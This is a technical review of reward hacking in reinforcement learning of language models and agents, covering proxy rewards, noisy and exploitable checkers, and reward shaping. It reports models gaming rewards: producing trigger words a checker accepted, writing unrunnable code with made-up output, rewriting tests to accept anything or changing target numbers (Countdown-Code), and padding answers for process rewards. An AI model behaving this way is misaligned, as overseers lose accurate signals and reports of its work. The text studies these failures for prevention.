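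The result still holds for the set of all policies close to the best one, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because both sets leave room for small changes in every direction. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies. If at least two policies on the list have different visit counts, there is a useful proxy that loses some distinctions but reverses none. As the true reward gradually changes into a different one, two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, and the reward at the first tie is such a proxy. Using a proxy to choose among five saved versions of an agent may therefore be safe in a way that training on it is not, since training adjusts probabilities continuously.

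The theorem rules out a guarantee, but that doesn't mean training will go wrong. A single misordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict for this reason.

### A correlation that holds only for familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers choose a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and picking a quantity that correlates with the goal under that behaviour. Their formal definition requires the proxy to have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a stated base policy produces. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

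One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is a low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under the base policy, which imitates human driving, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. Cars trained on average speed learned to block a motorway's on-ramp. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely and the average speed rose, but the cars on the ramp were stuck. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the base policy's data contained almost no cases where the correlation fails.

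Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_{\pi}(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1$$

Each Δ is the new policy's improvement over the base policy on one of the two rewards, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of (discounted) time a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, so χ² measures how far the new policy's distribution of state-action visits has moved from the base policy's.

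Suppose that $r$ is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the square-root term is 0.6 and the true reward has risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the square-root term is 1.2 and the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

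The bound justifies training on the proxy minus a penalty for visiting states and actions at different rates from the base policy. Developers of language models usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained and base policies' action probabilities instead. KL divergence grows much less than χ² when rare events become common. If a state–action pair goes from 0.1 to 10 per cent of the agent's time, that change alone adds 10 to the χ² divergence between the policies' visit rates but only 0.46 to the KL divergence between those rates.

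Action probabilities can also stay similar while the visited states change completely. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy had similar action probabilities, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in action probabilities is equivalent to penalising changes in visited states for a chatbot that writes a single response, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

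The table gives the median true reward over five runs in three simulations, where values closer to zero are better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic control | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
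| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

With the penalty on visits, training on the proxy achieved 84 per cent of the improvement available from the true reward in the traffic simulation and 86 per cent in the glucose simulation, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic simulation. A penalty can keep the agent in situations where the proxy is fairly accurate, but it can't add information the proxy lacks, and the pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.

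These results are also somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, and finding that strength requires the true reward. Their theory suggests a strength based on $r$, which a developer could estimate by applying a trusted measure to a sample of the base policy's attempts.

### Random errors slow learning

For a pass-or-fail checker, the prediction can be more exact. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, assume that the checker's errors are random, so the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. Let $p$ be the agent's success rate, $\alpha$ the false-positive rate and $\beta$ the false-negative rate. The mean reward is then

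$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha = \alpha + Jp$$

where $J = 1-\alpha-\beta$ is Youden's J. Group-relative training subtracts this mean. On average, a success is left with

$$(1-\beta) - (\alpha + Jp) = J(1-p)$$

and a failure with

$$\alpha - (\alpha + Jp) = -Jp$$

A perfect checker would give successes $1-p$ and failures $-p$, so random errors multiply the average learning signal by $J$. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the gap between successes and failures becomes $J/\sigma$.

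Rad and colleagues then derive how the success rate on one task changes over training time, with $\eta$ as the learning rate:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

If J is positive, the success rate rises towards 100 per cent, and noise in the checker affects only how quickly. If J is zero, the success rate stays where it is, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero. In the paper's experiments, which trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks with artificially flipped rewards, accuracy on separate validation tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

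The rate can differ a great deal, however. A checker with a false-positive rate of 20 per cent and a false-negative rate of 10 per cent has a J of 0.70. On tasks that the agent passes 40 per cent of the time, the gap $J/\sigma$ is 1.40, compared with 2.04 for a perfect checker. On tasks that it passes 5 per cent of the time, the gap is 1.65, compared with 4.59. The same checker provides 69 per cent of the ideal signal on the easier tasks and 36 per cent on the harder ones.

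Learning also slows near the end if the checker rejects some correct work. The remaining share of failures then shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, rather than the $1/t^2$ of a checker with no false negatives. In practice, training stops after a fixed number of steps, so a delay can look like a permanent loss. Gupta and Joshi report final scores from Rad and colleagues' experiments at a J of 0.3. The score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a checker without errors.

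### Errors that the agent can learn to trigger

Real checkers seldom make random errors. A parser rejects answers in a particular format, and a judge model may approve responses that open with a particular phrase. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on the task or on some property of the response. If it depends on a property of the response, the agent can learn to avoid the property when it causes a false negative, or to produce it when it causes a false positive. A false positive that the agent can learn to produce in this way is an exploitable error.

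To compare these errors in a controlled experiment, they trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, which has exact answers. They added one type of error at a time to an otherwise perfect checker and trained for 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 new problems per step. They then tested each model on 500 new problems and graded the responses with the perfect checker. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

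| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
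| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The models learned to avoid systematic false negatives. When the checker rejected a common format, they stopped using it and then learned normally. Even a checker that rejected every response in English, and so began with a false-negative rate of almost 100 per cent, only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive text that caused the language detector to misclassify its responses.

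Systematic false positives did far more harm. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100 per cent by about step 50. Nearly every attempt then earned the same reward, so the agent had nothing left to learn from and its accuracy stopped rising. The model trained with the "Certainly" checker began its responses with that word and otherwise reasoned mostly as before. The model trained with the "python" checker wrote code it could not run and made up the output.

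The plateaus may overstate how much the model's arithmetic improved. When Egashira and colleagues made the untrained Qwen model's word choice less random, its accuracy rose from 20.6 to 53.3 per cent. Part of the rise to 64.3 per cent under the "Certainly" checker may therefore come from less random word choice.

The "python" result also shows where the theory of random errors fails. This checker accepted every right answer, so its J was 1 minus the false-positive rate and could never fall below zero. The theory therefore predicts that accuracy will rise or at worst stay the same, but accuracy collapsed. The theory assumes that every failure has the same chance of being accepted. With a planted trigger, the checker always accepts some failures and rejects the rest, and training reinforces the accepted failures as strongly as right answers. In Rad and colleagues' own analysis, when several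 kinds of response are equally correct, GRPO ends up favouring the one that was most common at the start. Training treats a wrong response that the checker always accepts as another correct kind, so it may end up favouring that response if it is common enough at the start.

### Plateau or collapse

To explain why "Certainly" stopped progress while "python" destroyed it, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

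$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the group-relative advantage that a perfect checker would give response $y$. The conditional advantage is positive if responses with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 attempts at a problem are right. The standard deviation of the true reward is 0.4, so a right answer has an advantage of +2 and a wrong one has −0.5. If ten attempts contain some phrase and four of those are right, the phrase's conditional advantage is (4 × 2 − 6 × 0.5)/10 = 0.5. If none of the ten are right, it is −0.5.

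Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a certain three-word phrase. These four runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
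| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage are part of ordinary working, so the model learned them along with correct arithmetic and then stopped improving. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions endlessly without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common. The model learned to answer correctly before it learned to use this phrase, which then disappeared.

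The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues compared the checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start, but training with it ended worse, probably because it rewarded the model for consistently erring in the direction it accepted.

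A trigger also does less damage when it works less reliably. When "python" earned a reward only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower than normal but no longer ended in complete collapse. The Qwen run got worse at first, then started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 per cent, the models did not exploit the trigger and learned almost normally. A likely reason is that a right answer always earned the reward, which gave it an advantage over an unreliable trigger.

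A checker that ruins one model can also be harmless to another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word "python" during training, so the checker's fault didn't affect it.

The general pattern held with two other training algorithms, over three repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters. But the task was simple arithmetic and the errors were planted. The phrases in the larger experiment all appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of responses before training, so the results provide little evidence about triggers that appear once in thousands of attempts. That experiment also had only one run per phrase, and a time limit ended 18 of the runs early.

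Egashira and colleagues also tried using the perfect checker for some of the training steps. Using it once every ten steps was mostly enough for models that would have plateaued to keep improving, though with a delay. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, and only using the perfect checker once every two steps prevented it. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer and so provided no training signal, and all further learning came from the steps with the perfect checker. The continued presence of a trigger is therefore not evidence that this approach has failed.

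### Signals with natural faults

Researchers had measured over-optimisation well before these experiments. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it systematically in language models, using a large reward model in place of the true objective and a smaller one as the proxy. Later studies have found similar divergences between proxy and true objective with many kinds of reward.

In Choudhury's household text games, the agent's success rate eventually fell while its process reward kept rising, even though his method included a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy's action probabilities. This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' argument that such a penalty may not be enough. Replacing the reward model did help. After each round of training, Choudhury had the new policy make another 10,000 attempts and trained a new process reward model on them, so each new model was trained on behaviour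 that the old one misjudged. Success on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9 per cent before the first round to 73.9, 85.8 and 88.1 per cent after the three rounds. It levelled off only in the third, which Choudhury thinks was likely due to the small model's limited capacity.

Programs that supply rewards can have the same problem as learned reward models. Helff and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained a model against the logic-puzzle checker that tests only the predicted labels. The proxy and true rewards started to diverge after about 250 steps, and by step 500 they differed by 3.5 points out of 10.

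The outcome of training also depends partly on chance. In another study in the survey, a policy trained against a judge model on mathematics problems collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly by submitting empty responses. One successful run therefore doesn't show that the reward is safe.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small coding task in which the agent can either solve the problem or tamper with the test. The agent has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, for example using 3, 5 and 20 to make 35. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward comes from a program outside the agent's reach that checks the expression against the original problem.

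When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the proxy, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the actual task. The researchers then gave those six extra training before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. They filtered the solutions only by whether they passed the test, so the examples included some in which o4-mini had cheated, about 1.2 per cent of the total. Two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then reached peak cheating rates of 80 to 90 per cent during reinforcement learning. Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated, although it had the same examples and loophole.

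How the models cheated also depended on the examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the examples, rewrote the test to accept anything. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat without them changed the target number to one it could reach.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained cheating. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19 per cent when that share was 5 per cent, and was much higher when it was 10 or 20 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80 per cent in all three cases, but more slowly with fewer cheating examples. These results agree with Egashira and colleagues' finding that a trigger's initial frequency matters, although here the behaviour came from the earlier training.

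In a separate experiment on the same task, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also found that a model trained only on the proxy quickly learned to stop doing the arithmetic and edit the test instead.

Weak software tests can do much less harm if the agent cannot modify them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment (its analysis was fixed in advance) on test suites that naturally accept some wrong programs. The share of false positives did not grow during training in any of three model families, and it appeared to shrink in one. Gupta and Joshi describe what seems to be the same experiment, in which weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other tests by only 0.20. One plausible reason is that a bug that passes one task's tests does not help on another task, so training does not reinforce a general habit of exploiting weak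 tests.

However, the average did not show that nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. That reward was concentrated in tasks that could have been identified beforehand by inspecting the tests.

### Why some studies find noise harmless and others destructive

Most of the apparent contradictions between published conclusions on faulty rewards disappear once the type of error is specified. Gupta and Joshi's survey provides most of the comparisons in this table.

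| Type of error | Usual effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with positive J | Slower learning, or a lower score when training stops | 72.0% instead of 75.9% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped for 40% of questions |
| Reference answers copied from the model's own mistakes | A loss that grows with their number | 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers, 9.8 points with 100% |
| False positives confined to particular tasks | Inflated reward, little change in accuracy | Weak software tests |
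| Exploitable false positives | Plateau or collapse | The "Certainly" and "python" triggers |

The first row comes from Lv and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B and argued that models tolerate a lot of noise. With half of the questions flipped, where J is zero, the model did not learn, so the gain at 40 per cent was probably not the kind that even random rewards can produce. The second row comes from Zhu and Kang, who called noisy data destructive. A wrong reference answer taken from the model's own mistakes rewards an answer that the model already tends to give, whereas random flips reward no particular mistake.

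Even random errors can do lasting damage in some set-ups. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. Gupta and Joshi point out that a KL penalty changes what the theory predicts. The agent settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back to its starting policy. A lower J weakens the pull of the reward, so the agent settles closer to where it started, and longer training does not recover the loss. This kind of penalty protects against exploitation but can turn a delay in learning into a permanent loss, so a developer should set its strength according to the type of error the checker makes.

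J does not explain every result. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30 per cent of questions, although J was still 0.4. At least for short tasks, there is good evidence for the survey's broader conclusion that whether the agent can find and reproduce a checker's error matters more than how often the checker makes it.

### Predictions for long tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics problems, puzzles and short programs. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and concluded that nobody had studied how checker errors affect the training of agents on long tasks. The existing studies are mostly audits, which test whether an agent could exploit a checker but do not train an agent on it. The closest evidence from training is Choudhury's, which comes from games of at most 30 actions.

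Long tasks could make exploitation easier or harder. They give the agent more opportunities to find a loophole, and small changes in its choices can add up. If a new policy has a 2 per cent chance at each step of doing something the old one would not have done, 87 per cent of its 100-step attempts will include at least one such step. But each attempt also takes longer, so the agent makes fewer of them, and a trick that requires many steps in the right order is hard to find by chance. Without experiments, it isn't clear which effect is larger.

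A developer can still make a rough prediction for each known fault. Suppose the developers of the ten-feature job plan to reward the agent for each feature that passes the hidden suite. They know of four faults in the suite, and examine 200 attempts by the current agent to see how often each one matters.

| Fault in the suite | Share of attempts affected | True quality of those attempts | Prediction |
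|---|---|---|---|
| Network errors fail working features at random | 10% | Average | Slower learning |
| It rejects dates in one valid format | 15% | Average | Short delay while the agent changes format |
| It accepts forms that don't check the user's input | 30% | Above average | Plateau, with the checks still missing |
| It accepts pages that show only sample data | 12% | Well below average | Possible collapse into pages that do nothing |

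The sample data fault is the most urgent to fix, although it affects fewer attempts than two of the other faults. The predictions depend on Egashira and colleagues' findings about arithmetic also applying to software, which nobody has shown.

This method also misses faults that the current agent never triggers. If a trick appears in none of the 200 attempts, its true frequency could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Egashira and colleagues' training runs involved 128,000 attempts each, enough for a trick with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 to appear about 13 times. A short trial run that applies a trusted measure alongside the reward can reveal some of these faults if it lasts long enough. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers planted eight biases in judge models. The policy began to exploit six of them between 68 and 478 steps into training, so a trial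 of 50 steps would have missed all six.

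## Rewarding progress without changing which behaviour is best

An agent rewarded only when the whole task succeeds has nothing to learn from until its first success, so developers often add a bonus for progress. This bonus can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. The agent received a bonus for moving closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus on every lap.

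Suppose that moving from place A to place B, which is nearer the goal, earns 1, that moving back earns 0, and that reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the attempt. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that goes back and forth forever earns

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50.3$$

It therefore earns more by never arriving.

### Charging for retreat

The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential, such as the share of features that work. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives its usual reward plus

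$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in between appears twice, with a plus sign at the end of one step and a minus sign at the start of the next, so it cancels. If the potential is zero once the attempt is over, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so the bonus subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and cannot change which policy is best. In a task that never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero by itself if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

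The same cancellation happens from any later state. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaving as well as possible, the bonus changes it to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Every action in that state loses the same amount, so the best action does not change.

In the loop between A and B, let $\Phi(A) = 0$, $\Phi(B) = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Moving to B earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and moving back earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. The second reward comes one step later, so the discounted sum is 0.99 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0.

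It is easy to make mistakes that stop the bonuses from cancelling. If the designer leaves γ out and uses the plain change in potential as the bonus, but still trains with a discount factor of 0.99, each lap yields a net reward of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, because the penalty for retreating comes later than the reward for advancing and is discounted more. The terms also fail to cancel if a judge model supplies the potential and scores the same state differently each time. The software should therefore store the score at the end of each step and reuse it at the start of the next.

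Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus of another form can change the best policy in some environment, unless the designer makes further assumptions about how the environment works. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this remains true even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the environment's behaviour. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer needs a separate argument for it. Later work extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time, which is useful when developers retrain a progress estimator while the agent is learning.

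### The end of the attempt

If an attempt ends in a state with a potential above zero, the agent keeps the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ as extra reward. Suppose the coding agent earns 1 if all ten features work and 0 otherwise, the potential is the share of working features, and γ is 1. With nine features working, the agent can stop or rework some shared code. Reworking has a 30 per cent chance of getting all ten features working and a 70 per cent chance of leaving only two working.

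Under the true reward, reworking earns 0.3 on average and stopping earns nothing. With the leftover potential, stopping earns 0.9 and reworking earns 0.3 × (1 + 1) + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.74 on average, so the bonus changes the best choice from reworking to stopping.

Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode keeps the progress bonus from changing which behaviour is best. The last step then subtracts all the potential the agent has built up, which makes the bonus neutral. A developer who would rather have nine working features than two should therefore put that preference into the true reward. Using another constant for all endings changes the agent's incentives when the discount factor γ is below 1. A positive constant, for example, rewards the agent for finishing early, whether or not it has succeeded.

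### How a bad potential slows learning

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly training finds it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) studies algorithms that learn a value for each action in each state. It shows that adding the bonus has the same effect on their updates as raising the initial value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. The choice of potential therefore affects training speed, because a good one starts the values closer to correct and a bad one adds errors that training has to undo.

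For example, suppose a dead end has a potential of 1 although nothing of value follows it, and each visit moves the learner's estimate for one action a tenth of the way towards the true value. That estimate takes 22 visits to fall below 0.1. If the dead end offers five actions, the learner needs 110 visits to bring all five estimates below 0.1.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) make the same point about wasted exploration, but add that the damage is limited because the best policy doesn't change. That only helps if training lasts long enough, because an agent that learns more slowly ends up worse when the training budget is fixed.

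The ideal potential for each state is the best return the agent can obtain from it (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, slides on the original proof). With that potential, the best action in every state has a value of zero and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Nobody knows this potential in advance, since knowing it would mean having solved the task.

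### Potentials written as code

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write potentials for simulated robot arms. They gave GPT-4o a description of the simulator's variables, and it listed subtasks such as moving to an object and grasping it. It also wrote one function that determines the current subtask and another that computes overall progress. The robot's reward was the potential-based bonus plus a fixed reward for success. GPT-4o wrote the code before training began, so computing progress during training took little time.

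The trained robots succeeded almost every time on two of the harder tasks, taking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright. The other methods, which included rewards that experts had written by hand, succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time.

In an additional experiment, the robot received the progress value itself at every step instead of the change in it. Its success rate rose at first and then fell, while its total reward kept rising. The paper doesn't show what the robot was doing, but it may have been waiting near the end of the task instead of finishing it. A robot that waits at 90 per cent progress receives 0.9 at every step, which with a discount factor of 0.99 adds up to as much as 90. Under the potential-based bonus, it receives −0.009 at every step it waits there.

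The method needs exact variables, such as object positions, which a simulator provides but a camera does not. Zhang and colleagues caution that the language model may make mistakes in the code and that they have tested the method only in robotics. A mistake in the progress function would at worst slow learning, as long as the potential returns to zero at the end. The published formula does not set the potential to zero in the last state, although in these tasks any leftover potential would probably favour success.

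### Why the bonus vanishes in group-relative training

GRPO compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same task, and these attempts all start from the same state. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the total bonus of every attempt is $-\Phi(s_0)$. If $R_i$ is the ordinary reward of attempt $i$, subtracting the group's mean gives

$$\big(R_i - \Phi(s_0)\big) - \big(\mathrm{mean}(R) - \Phi(s_0)\big) = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)$$

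The standard deviation doesn't change either, so the bonus has no effect on the advantages. When the all-or-nothing suite scores every attempt at the ten-feature job 0, all the advantages are still zero after the bonus is added.

If a developer leaves out the final charge, the advantages reappear, because the total bonus is then the share of features that work at the end. That may well be a good reward, but it is a new objective, so the guarantee no longer applies. Another mistake is to use γ = 0.99 in the bonus and then add up the rewards without discounting. Each step then reduces the total reward by 1 per cent of the current potential, so 100 steps at 90 per cent progress reduce it by 0.9.

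A neutral bonus can therefore help only if training assigns credit to each step of an attempt separately. The table shows one attempt in which the agent builds five features, breaks one and stops.

| Step | Potential afterwards | Bonus for this step | Bonuses from this step to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds three features | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Builds two more | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Breaks one | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
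| Declares the job finished | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Many training methods credit a step with all the rewards from that step onwards. As the last column shows, the bonuses then add up to minus the potential at the start of that step, whatever the agent does next. The bonuses therefore do not change the average direction of the update, although a good potential can make the update less noisy. For example, if the potential is the chance of success, and an attempt reaches 80 per cent and then fails, the penalty falls mostly on the steps after that point.

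Crediting each step with its own bonus gives more immediate feedback. In the example, it separates the steps that built features from the one that broke something. But this credit is correct on average only if the potential equals the return that the current policy can expect from each state. With any other potential, training may favour actions that raise the potential without raising the chance of success, and the guarantee no longer protects against errors in the progress estimate.

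### Step scores that add up to zero

Process reward models usually score steps without using a potential function, and adding up their scores favours long answers. If each plausible step earns 1 and being correct earns 1 more, a wrong answer with twelve plausible steps earns 12, while a correct answer with four earns 5.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two corrections to this problem. The simpler one subtracts the attempt's average step score from every step:

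$$F'_t = F_t - \bar F$$

The corrected scores add up to zero, so the attempt's total reward is just the reward for a correct answer. In the example, the right answer now earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The other correction, ADOPS, adjusts the step scores only where they would change the order. It lowers a wrong attempt's scores until its total is just below that of the best right attempt, and raises the scores of right attempts where necessary.

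Forbes and colleagues tested both corrections on about 84,000 stored attempts at 5,750 questions from many subjects, with each line labelled 1 or −1. They checked which attempts had the highest total reward for their question. With the uncorrected scores, 10.6 per cent of all attempts came top, and about three in ten of those were wrong. With either correction, every correct attempt came top and no wrong ones did.

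Another 44.8 per cent of all attempts were right but did not rank first under the uncorrected scores. This figure exaggerates the problem, because it includes right attempts that ranked below other right attempts with more good lines. The perfect result for the simple correction follows from its arithmetic. The study trained no model, so it shows that the corrections remove an incentive, but not that they help a model learn.

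The simple correction preserves the ranking of whole attempts, but the average it subtracts depends on steps the model has not yet taken. Suppose an answer has four lines and the first two score 0. If the model then writes two lines of padding that score 1 each, the average is 0.5 and the corrected scores are −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5. If it instead writes two lines that score 0, all four corrected scores are 0. Both answers total 0, but the last two lines add up to 1 with padding and 0 without it. A training method that credits each step only with later rewards would still favour padding. Under a potential-based bonus, both continuations would receive the same total bonus from the third line onwards.

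### The lowest score instead of the sum

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace the exploitation of process reward models to the practice of summing step rewards. Their method, PURE, defines the value of a step as the lowest process reward from that step onwards, which adding more plausible steps can never raise. Suppose a sound solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and a padded one has twenty steps that score 0.7 and one false step that scores 0.1. Summing favours the padded solution, by 14.1 to 2.6, while taking the minimum favours the sound one, by 0.8 to 0.1.

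With three base models, training on the sum collapsed at the beginning, while training on the minimum achieved about the same reasoning performance as training on verified answers. The best model, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was trained with process rewards, plus verified rewards for a tenth of the data. It solved 82.5 per cent of the problems in AMC23, a mathematics competition, and averaged 53.3 per cent over five benchmarks. Since even random rewards can raise this base model's scores, the difference between the sum and the minimum is more informative than the final scores.

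PURE has no proof that it preserves the best policy. Using the minimum step score also creates an incentive to write answers with hardly any content, because they contain no step that could score badly. When Tiwari and colleagues rewarded a policy with the lowest step score from a process reward model, it learned to give the same empty sentence every time. Cheng and colleagues still encountered some reward hacking with PURE, and adding verified rewards reduced it further. A developer who uses the minimum should therefore keep a reward for the finished result.

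### Progress as a change in the chance of success

Another approach defines progress by how much an action raises the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues (2024) worked on this idea for reasoning problems, and Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, applied it to agents. They distinguish an action's promise, the chance that the attempt will succeed after it, from its progress, the difference between this chance and the chance before the action:

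$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the chance of success in the state, averaged over the actions the policy might choose. An action that lowers the chance from 90 to 85 per cent has more promise than one that raises it from 20 to 40 per cent, but its progress is negative and the other's is positive. The two measures rank actions in the same state identically, since $V(s_t)$ is the same for all of them.

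If the environment is deterministic and the only reward comes at the end, the chance of success before an action equals the chance after the previous one. Progress is then the change in promise from one action to the next, and the sum over the attempt is

$$\sum_t A(s_t,a_t) = R - V(s_0)$$

where $R$ is the final result. This is potential-based shaping in which the leftover potential does no harm, because it is the true outcome. An accurate measure of progress would therefore rank whole attempts exactly as the outcome does.

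The assumption of a deterministic environment fails when customers, websites or other people respond unpredictably. Suppose a booking agent has a 60 per cent chance of success when it searches for a flight. The chance rises to 80 per cent if seats are available and falls to 40 per cent if not. If the agent's next action is average, comparing the chance of success before and after gives that action +20 or −20 points of progress, although the difference was due to luck.

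Xi and colleagues train a model to predict promise, and add a penalty for errors in the predicted change in promise between consecutive steps. If the model overestimates promise by 10 points throughout an attempt, this penalty is zero, but it is large if the error jumps from +10 to −10. The penalty brings progress into training, but the model's score still represents promise. The training labels combine the model's own predictions for later steps with the final outcome, which avoids the need to run many continuations from each state.

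The table shows results with Qwen2.5-3B when the agent kept the eight highest-scoring partial attempts at each step and tried eight continuations of each. WebShop is the simulated shop, BabyAI is a set of navigation tasks, and TextCraft is a game of making items from ingredients. The figures are success rates, except for BabyAI, where they are task rewards.

| Task | Outcome model | Promise model | AgentPRM |
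|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

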